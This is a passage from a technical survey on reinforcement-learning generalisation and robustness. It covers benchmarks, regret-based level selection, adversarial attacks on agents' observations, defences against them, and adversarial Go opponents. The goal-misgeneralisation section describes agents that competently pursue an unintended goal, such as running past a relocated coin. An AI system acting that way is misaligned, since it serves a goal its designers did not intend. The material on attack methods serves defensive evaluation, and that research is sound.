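A new Procgen level differs from the old ones in layout, colours and objects, so a drop in performance on new levels can't be traced to any one change. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a platform game in which researchers can change one visual feature and leave the physics and rewards alone. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings. For a standard PPO agent, changing the agent's own appearance reduced the average success rate from 76 to 60 percent. New backgrounds reduced it from 90 to 42 percent, and image filters, such as a shift in hue or brightness, from 83 to 11 percent. These figures use the best value each run reached at any point in training, so a policy frozen at the end could do worse.

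This game mostly rewards moving forward, so an agent can earn much of the reward without finishing the level. When the colour of the level's layout changed from cyan to red, agents still covered 96 percent of their earlier distance, but their success rate fell from 86 to 32 percent. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reporting distance and success alongside return.

Most generalisation benchmarks are still games or robot tasks. *Building2Building* (2026) introduces a benchmark for real-world applications and warns that years of testing on the same few benchmarks may have produced algorithms that suit them rather than generalise.

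### Why it is harder than in supervised learning

An image classifier usually gets one guess, so its best strategy is to name the most likely label. An agent that makes a series of decisions can learn from the results of earlier ones, which changes the best policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrated this with a task in which the agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess.

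Suppose that, given everything in the training data, a new picture has a 60 percent chance of being a shirt and a 40 percent chance of being a coat. An episode ends after at most 20 guesses. Here are three possible policies:

- Always guess "shirt". This is right immediately in 60 percent of cases and wrong every time in the other 40 percent, for an average cost of 0.4 × 20 = 8. Without the limit of 20, it would go on failing forever in those cases.
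- Guess "shirt", then switch to "coat" if that is wrong. This always succeeds by the second guess and costs 0.4 on average.
- Guess at random each time, without remembering earlier guesses. The best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives about 0.55 for "shirt" and 0.45 for "coat". The average cost is 0.98.

Training does not reward the agent for switching to a different label after a wrong guess, because once it has learned the labels of its training pictures, its first guess is always right. When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on this task, it repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures. A version that ruled out labels it had already tried performed equally well in training and better on the test.

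They describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a task in which the agent's observations leave part of the state hidden. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. The training data $D$ are compatible with many possible MDPs, and each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one of them, $M$, according to its probability given $D$. If those probabilities are right, the return in this imagined task equals the expected return at test time:

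$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big].$$

Even when the agent can see the whole state, it may need a memory to generalise well, because its experience during the episode is evidence about which environment it is in. Without a memory, the best policy may have to randomise, and may even have to take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the windows of each enclosure, and looking through the windows works 95 percent of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on the map. In a new zoo, the windows are the better choice unless the robot reads new maps correctly more than 95 percent of the time. With enough training zoos it would, and the map would then be the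 better choice in new zoos too.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, approximates the epistemic POMDP with four policies. Each trains on its own random sample of the training levels and is penalised for differing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four makes likely. On unseen levels, LEEP beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO ended up worse than the untrained network it started from, but LEEP did not. LEEP requires training four networks instead of one, and Ghosh and colleagues call four samples a crude approximation.

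Test scores also depend on how actions are chosen from the policy. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and the evaluator can either sample from these or always take the most probable action. In the Procgen game Miner, Keshari found that the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Always taking the most probable action may make the agent repeat a failing route, although Keshari did not isolate the cause. In another game, Fruitbot, the most probable action did better, so there is no standard correction and evaluators have to state which rule they used. Of eleven published codebases that tested on held-out levels, nine sampled actions without an explicit setting for this in the evaluation code.

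### More levels, regularisation and altered images

Adding training levels is the most direct way to improve generalisation, and it need not take much extra computation if a level generator already exists. The CoinRun agents all trained for the same number of steps, regardless of the number of levels. Going from 100 levels to an unlimited supply lowered the larger network's training score by about 1 point and the smaller network's by almost 9. In many Procgen games, the training score eventually rose as levels were added, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum. Larger networks also generalised better, but they needed more computation. A standard run of 200 million steps on one game took about 24 GPU-hours, and an easy-setting run took about 3.

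When training levels are scarce, engineers can use regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Cobbe and colleagues tested several techniques in CoinRun with 500 training levels. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers. They also tried data augmentation, covering random rectangles of each image with random colours. Every technique helped on unseen levels, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using the best one alone. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these techniques. Dropout and random actions both slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the training to 512 million steps.

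Ghosh and colleagues explain why randomness can help but is unreliable. An agent may need to explore at random in an unfamiliar maze, but it should follow the route it knows in a familiar one. A general bonus for randomness rewards it in both cases, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best one.

Augmentation can also destroy information the task requires. On the hardest KAGE-Bench settings, colouring random patches improved results in 7 of 8 cases but left large gaps. Training with random cropping and resizing failed to converge. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this failure to the loss of exact screen positions, which the agent needs to time its jumps.

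Another option is to train agents to imitate demonstrations. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) withheld some information about the task from the human demonstrators. On Procgen's Maze and Heist, which the paper describes as the suite's hardest games for generalisation, agents that imitated these demonstrators did about as well on 200 training levels as agents that imitated fully informed ones. On unseen levels, the first group's scores kept improving with training, while the second group's declined slightly.

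### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, drawing properties such as friction and motor strength at random from ranges the engineer chooses. The engineer tries to make them wide enough that the real world resembles another version of the simulator.

The robotics company Figure AI used randomised simulation to train the walking controller of its Figure 02 humanoid. According to the company's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), thousands of simulated robots with different physical parameters trained one network in parallel, on varied terrain and with trips, slips and shoves. The simulation produced years of experience in a few hours. The network then ran on real robots without further tuning, and the company shows ten of them walking with it. The reward also encouraged imitation of recorded human walking, and a fast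 feedback loop on the real robot corrected errors in motor torque. The company gives no fall rates and no comparison with a controller trained without randomisation, so its account is evidence that the combination can work but not of how much randomisation contributed.

The method needs extra simulation, and it can reduce the return on any particular robot because one policy has to suit all the variants. It also maximises the average return over a distribution chosen by the engineer, so situations that are rare in that distribution have little influence on training.

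### Choosing training levels by regret

Instead of drawing levels at random, a program can pick those on which the current policy has the most to gain. The regret of a policy in a context is the shortfall from the best possible return there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c).$$

With the bridge closed, the nine-rule card delivers 31 parcels on time and the network delivers 45, so the card's regret is at least 14. If a storm prevents any van from delivering more than 10 parcels, a policy that delivers 10 has no regret, even though its return is low. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would waste training on such storms.

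Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for selecting training levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of high-regret levels. In some rounds it samples new levels, estimates the policy's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the policy on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and scores the edited versions. Both methods spend computing time on episodes used only to score levels rather than to train the policy.

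The weak point is the estimate of regret, because nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level. A common substitute is the highest return that any run has achieved on it so far. If no run has solved a difficult level, the estimated regret can be close to zero even when the true regret is large. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes another approach, which trains two agents and uses the difference between their returns. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Its replacement, maximised negative advantage, found such levels more reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) avoids regret and favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

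### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Most of the failures described so far are failures of capability, in which the agent gets stuck, falls or acts at random. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues something other than what the designers rewarded. The reward may be correct, unlike in the boat race, where the points encouraged circling.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and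 a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though the training reward had not distinguished between colour and shape.

An ordinary held-out test cannot detect the CoinRun failure, because the coin is at the end of the unseen levels too. The gap could be zero. Testing for goal misgeneralisation takes a few more steps:

1. List the features that coincide with the reward in training, such as the coin's position, its colour or a nearby wall.
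2. Build test levels in which one of these features and the reward come apart, and change as little else as possible.
3. Count separately how often the agent gets the reward, how often it reaches the other feature instead, and how often it dies or gets stuck.
4. Work out how often an agent that ignored the rewarded object would reach it by accident. Langosco and colleagues did this by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so they were not ignoring it entirely.

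Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but other environments can need more. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that domain randomisation needed about 10 percent of levels with the cheese elsewhere. They explain that a small share can fail because a policy with the wrong goal loses little return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one in 1 percent of levels, the policy loses at most 0.01 of average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may settle on it.

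Regret-based selection can make those rare levels much more common in training, because a policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on them. In the cheese maze, the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were simple, worked in all three of their environments even when the share was 1 in 100,000. Estimated regret was less dependable. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Few runs scored well on the levels that distinguished the goals, so the method underestimated how much the policy could improve there.

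Improving an agent's general competence is not a safe alternative. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. A more accurate model would reduce the policy's mistakes but could make it better at reaching the wrong goal. Regret-based training is also limited, because designers must be able to produce levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

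## Robustness: measuring how a policy does under attack and disturbance

In a robustness test, the evaluator looks for the disturbance that does the most harm, so the result depends on how hard they search. If a policy's return drops to 2,000 under attack, it can fall at least that low, and a better attack might push it lower.

### What an attacker can change

A disturbance can affect the policy's observations, its actions or how the environment responds, and in some tasks an opponent can change the state through its own actions. An error in the observations alone, such as a wrong GPS reading of a van's position, doesn't change the true state.

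Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also count rewards and the policy itself as targets of attack. Tampering with rewards harms the policy during training, whereas the attacks in this section target a policy that is already trained.

For false observations, the standard model is the state-adversarial MDP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: an adversary $\nu$, and for each state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may show. At each step the adversary picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the policy chooses its action from that. The environment then produces the reward and the next state from the true $s$. The set usually contains every observation in which no single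 number has moved by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. In their Atari experiments it was 1/255, which is one brightness level of a pixel. For simulated robots, researchers rescale the observations first and typically use budgets between 0.05 and 0.15.

The worst-case return of a policy is its return under the most harmful adversary, $\min_{\nu} J(\pi \circ \nu)$, where $\pi \circ \nu$ means the policy acting on what $\nu$ shows it. In practice, evaluators report the lowest return they have found. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, also report the relative degradation,

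$$\frac{J(\pi \circ \nu) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi)}.$$

In their tests, the return of an ordinary PPO policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, fell from 4,662 to 336 under attack, a degradation ratio of −0.93. This ratio can make a weak policy look good. On the four-legged Ant, one of their policies went from 1,709 to 1,648, a loss of less than 4 percent. Another lost 44 percent, going from 5,024 to 2,825, but still earned far more under attack than the first. Evaluators should therefore report the returns with and without the attack alongside the ratio.

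In a small task with a fixed policy, a computer can find the strongest adversary exactly, much as it would find an optimal policy. Finding the most robust policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a three-state task in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. They also prove that sometimes no policy is best from every state, so designers may have to decide which states matter more.

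### Attacks from weak to strong

The simplest attack adds random noise within the budget. This imitates a poor sensor reasonably well, but it does not search for the errors that worsen the policy's performance.

Gradient attacks do make that attempt. The attacker calculates how a small change in each input would raise some measure of harm $\mathcal{L}$, then changes the inputs accordingly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

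$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Attacks also differ in their objectives. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most. The critic attack searches for one that leads to an action of low estimated value, using the value network trained alongside the policy. If that network is inaccurate, the attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's robustness.

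In the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack, the evaluator freezes the policy, runs it and trains a new value function to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An extra training term stops the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would mislead the attacker's search. The attacker then searches for the false observation $\hat{s}$ that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest $Q$ in the true state $s$.

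The strongest attacks train the adversary by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one such attack, SA-RL. A frozen policy and its environment together form an ordinary MDP for the adversary, whose action is the change to the observation and whose reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any standard algorithm, such as PPO, can therefore train the adversary without access to the policy's weights or gradients. In PA-AD, a trained adversary picks a harmful action, and a gradient step finds the false observation that pushes the policy towards it. This shrinks the search considerably on complex robots such as the simulated Humanoid, which has 348 numbers in its observation and 17 in its action.

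These are the average returns that Li and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO policies without any defence:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Critic | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| RS | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
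| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

An evaluator who stopped testing after MAD would report that the Walker2d policy loses 3 percent of its return. The ranking of the attacks by damage also varies by robot. MAD did more damage than RS on HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did less than RS on Hopper, so results from one attack can't replace tests with the others.

### Damage that builds up over an episode

FGSM, PGD and MAD choose each false observation for its immediate effect. But even the largest change in action is often harmless, while a small one can lead to a long delay later. Suppose a false position reading makes the delivery van turn one street early, which adds a minute. The early turn leads to the bridge ramp, where a second false reading sends the van to the wrong district, which adds forty minutes. A test that examines one observation at a time would record the first error as trivial.

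RS accounts for future rewards through $Q$, but it learns $Q$ from runs without an attacker, so its estimates are for a policy that sees correctly from the next step on. RS therefore has no incentive to cause the early turn if a van with a working GPS would turn round. SA-RL trains on whole episodes under continuous attack, so it can learn to combine the two errors.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) show the effect in a grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary may shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The agent follows an exactly optimal policy and walks straight to the target when there is no adversary, but the best adversary makes it run into a trap repeatedly. The policy involves no neural network, so making neural networks less sensitive to small input changes would not remove this weakness. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS made the robot stop moving, whereas the trained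 adversary made it run backwards, which explains the negative returns in the table.

The timing of an attack matters even more if the agent has a memory. *ARB4WM*, a benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), tests four agents that learn a model of their environment and update an internal estimate of the state with each new image. One false image can corrupt that estimate for many steps. Across 20 simulated control tasks, early or frequent attacks were especially harmful. Attacks on the internal estimate or on predicted values could do as much damage as direct attacks on the choice of action.

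*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), another recent benchmark, uses only attacks that choose each false observation separately, without planning ahead. It tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence at five budgets from 0 to 0.05. Each score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the undisturbed policy, so 1 means no loss. In a lunar landing game, an agent trained with DQN scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, so FGSM did more damage even though PGD searches more thoroughly. This can happen because both attacks maximise a loss at the current observation rather than minimise the return.

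High scores on this measure need checking too. A PPO agent in the same game scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because the agent already played badly and the disturbance sometimes helped it. In a highway driving task, another PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which is the score a policy would get if it ignored its observations.

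### How many attackers are enough

A trained adversary has its own settings, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned one makes the policy it attacks look robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied how much this matters by testing each policy against 2,328 learned attackers (432 RS, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD). They say earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

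To test whether fewer attack configurations would be enough, researchers trained policies with six defences and attacked each with the same 432 configurations of PA-AD. They listed the strongest 5 percent (about 22) against each defence and measured the overlap between lists as the number of configurations on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was low, so an evaluator who tunes attackers against one defence and reuses them on another will tend to overestimate the second defence's robustness.

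They also found that the usual summary statistics can pick the wrong policy. Of five policies in one comparison, the mean and the median both favoured one that collapsed against some attackers over one that never did. They recommend the minimum and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return against the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. Here is an invented example with 20 attackers:

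| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Return against 18 of the attackers | 90 each | 70 each |
| Return against the other two | 10 and 0 | 60 and 50 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 68.5 |
| Median | 90 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 50 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 (worst 2 attackers) | 5 | 55 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 (worst 10 attackers) | 73 | 67 |

Policy Y is clearly better at $\alpha = 0.1$, but X is better at $\alpha = 0.5$. The ranking also reversed in the real data on Walker2d, where the defence that Andam and colleagues propose beat the older SA-Reg for $\alpha$ up to 0.02 but did worse above that. A small $\alpha$ suits uses in which a rare failure is unacceptable, but choosing $\alpha$ belongs with the other decisions about how to pick between candidates.

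Even the minimum score across attackers can hide a policy's worst episodes. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters before averaging. If a policy crashed in a fifth of its episodes, this average could exclude every crash. Their CVaR averages over attackers, so it also reveals little about the worst individual episodes. Readers concerned about single accidents also need the distribution of results across episodes.

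Testing six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or almost a year on one CPU, excluding the search for good training settings. This averages roughly 36 minutes per attacker, since each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary trained for 2 million steps, as long as the policy it attacked. Drawing attacker settings at random takes less compute. In a test with RS attacks against one defence, random searches of 7 to 56 configurations never beat the full grid of 144, but the larger ones came close to its strongest attacks.

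### Two papers, opposite rankings

Published worst-case returns are hard to compare even when the robot and budget match. Li and colleagues and Andam and colleagues both tested three established defences on HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.15:

| Defence | Li: no attack | Li: worst | Andam: no attack | Andam: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (SA in Li) | 4,780 | 1,443 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 4,739 | 1,327 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
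| WocaR | 4,723 | 2,270 | 5,666 | −89 |

WocaR has the best worst-case return of the three defences in Li and colleagues' paper and the worst in Andam and colleagues', which used more attackers. The policies themselves must have differed between the papers, because the other two defences scored much higher in the second, and a harder search for attacks can only lower the result for a given policy. The harder search may also have found an attack on WocaR that Li and colleagues missed, which would partly explain its lower ranking.

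They may differ for several reasons. Li and colleagues used the official code for each defence, while Andam and colleagues wrote their own and made deliberate changes. The original WocaR code assumes disturbances of 0.01 on every robot when working out which actions an attacker could induce, whereas the new version gradually raises them to the full budget. The new version also includes weights for critical states, which the WocaR paper describes but the official code omits. Andam and colleagues state that they did not add SA-Reg's penalty to other methods, yet their pseudocode for WocaR contains a weighted form of it, so it is unclear exactly what they trained. They also used a newer version of the simulator than the existing code uses.

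The two studies also selected policies differently. Li and colleagues trained 17 policies per method, chose the median one by its returns without attacks and under the attacks that need less computation, and ran the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks only on that policy. Andam and colleagues searched over training settings, trained with three random seeds and kept the settings with the best robust performance. Li and colleagues averaged returns over 50 episodes, while Andam and colleagues took the interquartile mean over 1,000.

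The figures −89 and 2,270 each describe particular trained networks under a particular set of attacks, not the robustness of WocaR as a method. Running the same attackers on both sets of networks would show how much of the gap comes from the search. Each paper also proposes a defence that ranks first on HalfCheetah in its own tests, so a buyer or regulator has good reason to repeat the attacks on the policy they are considering.

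### Bounds that hold for every attack

Attacks can show that a policy is weak but can't prove that it is safe, which is what certified bounds aim to do. Interval propagation, the simplest method, starts with the range of values that each input can take within the attack budget. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit, layer by layer. For a positive weight, the lowest output comes from the lowest input, and for a negative weight, it comes from the highest. The final ranges contain every output that an attack within the budget could produce. If the lower bound on the chosen action's score exceeds the upper bound on every other action's score, no such attack can change the choice.

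Interval propagation usually gives ranges that are too wide, because it treats units as independent even when they depend on the same input. Suppose a reading lies between 4 and 6, two units both copy it, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval propagation combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other and returns a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate over layers. Methods such as CROWN track some of the dependence and give tighter ranges, but need more computation.

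Andam and colleagues compared similar bounds with the largest change in action that a ten-step search found, and reported a very large gap. The true maximum lies between the two, because a search can miss the worst case and a bound can overstate it.

The gap can make a certificate useless for telling policies apart. Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the share of actions that provably stay the same under any attack within the budget. For an ordinary agent in the video game Pong, this share was zero, and a PGD attack lowered its score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. The share was also zero for one of their defended agents, but the same attack did not lower its score.

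A certificate for actions is also some way from a certificate for return. If every action in an episode is certified, the attacker cannot alter that episode at all. Once a single action is open to change, the policy may end up in states that the certified run never visited. Zhang and colleagues do prove a general limit on the loss of return:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, R_{\max}\, D,$$

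where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D$ is the most that an attack can shift the policy's action probabilities in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $19{,}802\, R_{\max} D$. Two returns can never differ by more than $200\, R_{\max}$ in such a task, so the limit is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01. It is still useful as a reason to keep $D$ small in training, which several defences do.

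### Opponents in Go

When the attacker is another player, it is limited by the rules of the game rather than by an attack budget. It makes legal moves that lead the victim into positions the victim handles badly, without falsifying any observations.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97 percent of their games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

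## Robustness: training for it and what it costs in return

Engineers often make image classifiers more robust by attacking them during training. Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this with PPO, feeding the policy false observations in half of its training steps. On the simulated robot Hopper, the return without attacks fell from 3,168 to 174. When they attacked every step, it fell to 6. Both policies had lower worst-case returns than the undefended one. One likely reason is that a policy collects its own training data, so a robot that falls over at every attack gathers very little data about walking. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it still receives the correct label for each picture under attack.

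More successful methods either add a penalty to the ordinary training loss or train the policy and an attacker in turns.

### Penalties that keep the action steady

The penalty methods minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the negative of PPO's objective and $\kappa$ is a fixed weight. They differ in the second term.

SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, penalises the largest change in the action probabilities that a false observation within the budget can cause:

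$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-Reg}} = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Penalising it makes sense because the limit on lost return from the previous section shrinks as the action probabilities become steadier. For a robot that draws its actions from a bell curve of fixed width, $D$ is half the square of the shift in the mean, with the shift measured in standard deviations. If the policy steers at 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the worst false reading moves the average to 0.9, the shift is two standard deviations and the penalty is 2.

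An ordinary gradient search for the worst reading gets stuck at the true observation, where it starts, because the penalty is flat there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add noise to the search or minimise an upper bound calculated from the network's weights. Robust training does not always lower the natural return. On the simulated Humanoid, the noisy search raised both the worst-case return, from 884 to 6,074, and the natural return, from 5,271 to 6,624. But in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, SA-Reg reduced the natural return on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632 while raising the worst-case return from −660 to 3,028. On Hopper, the largest $\kappa$ they tried reduced the natural return to 1,436.

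SA-Reg penalises any change of action, harmful or not. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which takes account of whether the action was good. RADIAL computes bounds on what the network can output under attack, then uses the lowest probability they allow for a recorded action if its advantage was positive, and the highest if it was negative. It puts these pessimistic probabilities into PPO's usual formula. Suppose the bounds allow an average steering value from 0.3 to 0.9, and the recorded action was 0.5. RADIAL calculates that action's probability as though the average were 0.9, the value furthest away, if the action turned out well, and 0.5, the recorded action itself, if it turned out badly.

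The resulting loss is an upper bound on PPO's loss under any attack within the budget. RADIAL also has a version for DQN that penalises overlap between the possible values of different actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that this penalty works better for DQN than the upper bound.

Neither SA-Reg nor RADIAL accounts for damage that builds up over several steps. WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) does so with an extra network, $\underline{Q}$, which estimates the return if attacks continue for the rest of the episode. Its training target is

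$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state $s'$. Since the target for one state uses the estimate for the next, a wrong turn near the bridge ramp lowers the estimated value of the streets that lead there. WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions with a high $\underline{Q}$. Its published design also applies the SA-Reg penalty more heavily in states where the worst action would lose the most return.

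### Reweighting runs already collected

Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which Andam and colleagues propose, needs neither an extra network nor runs under attack. It takes the runs that ordinary training has collected and multiplies each run's return by how much more or less probable the run would be under attack:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)} \right) G_i.$$

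Here $G_i$ is the return of run $i$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the runs, and $\pi_{\text{worst}}$ contains the same pessimistic probabilities that RADIAL uses.

For example, suppose a van passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 if it turns correctly at both. It turns correctly with probability 0.8 at each junction, but only 0.4 under the worst false reading. In 100 recorded runs without an attacker, about 64 succeed. Each successful run gets a weight of (0.4/0.8)² = 0.25, so the estimated return under attack is 64 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.16, which matches the true value of 0.4².

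Longer runs make the weights unreliable. If an attack halves the probability of the recorded action at each of ten steps, the run's weight is about 0.001. A few other runs can get very large weights and dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues limit this by raising the attack budget gradually, using short windows instead of whole runs, and choosing estimators that vary less. They tested three ways of using the estimate in training, none of which was best on every robot: maximising it, minimising its squared difference from the natural return, and penalising it only when it falls below the natural return.

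In their timings on HalfCheetah, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, with a batch size close to that of the other methods. SA-Reg took 1.9 times as long, RADIAL 2.0 and WocaR 2.1.

### Training against a learned adversary

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, trains the policy against the kind of attacker that SA-RL uses for testing:

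1. Start with an untrained policy and an untrained attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker, run the policy on the false observations, and improve the policy with PPO.
3. Freeze the policy, run both again, and improve the attacker with PPO, as in SA-RL.
4. Return to step 2.

With the attacker frozen, the policy faces a partially observable task, because the false observation hides the true state. Earlier observations and actions can help it work out where it really is. In the grid with traps described in the previous section, a solver found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward despite the attacker. For robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory. They obtained these returns:

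| Training | HalfCheetah: natural | HalfCheetah: worst | Ant: natural | Ant: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| SA-Reg | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA-Reg | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The combination in the last row had the best worst-case return on all four robots tested. It reduced natural return by 13 percent on HalfCheetah and 6 percent on Ant. Memory alone did not help, since an LSTM policy trained without attacks still had negative worst-case returns on both robots.

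ATLA prepares a policy for the attackers used in training, but other attackers may still defeat it. When Andam and colleagues tested ATLA without memory or SA-Reg against their much larger collection of attackers, its worst-case return on HalfCheetah was only 343. ATLA took about twice as long to train as PPO, and almost four times as long with the PA-AD attacker.

### Uncertain dynamics

If a robot's floor may be slippery or its load heavier than expected, the uncertainty is in the transitions, not the observations, and the standard model is the robust MDP. The agent observes the true state, but an adversary picks the transition probabilities $P$ from a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$. Robust value iteration computes the best guaranteed return by repeating

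$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

This update treats each state-action pair separately, so it is correct only if the adversary's choice for one pair does not restrict its choices for the others. Researchers usually assume this independence, known as rectangularity, because it makes the calculation manageable. Without it, the worst transitions depend on one another, and the algorithm can't solve for them one at a time.

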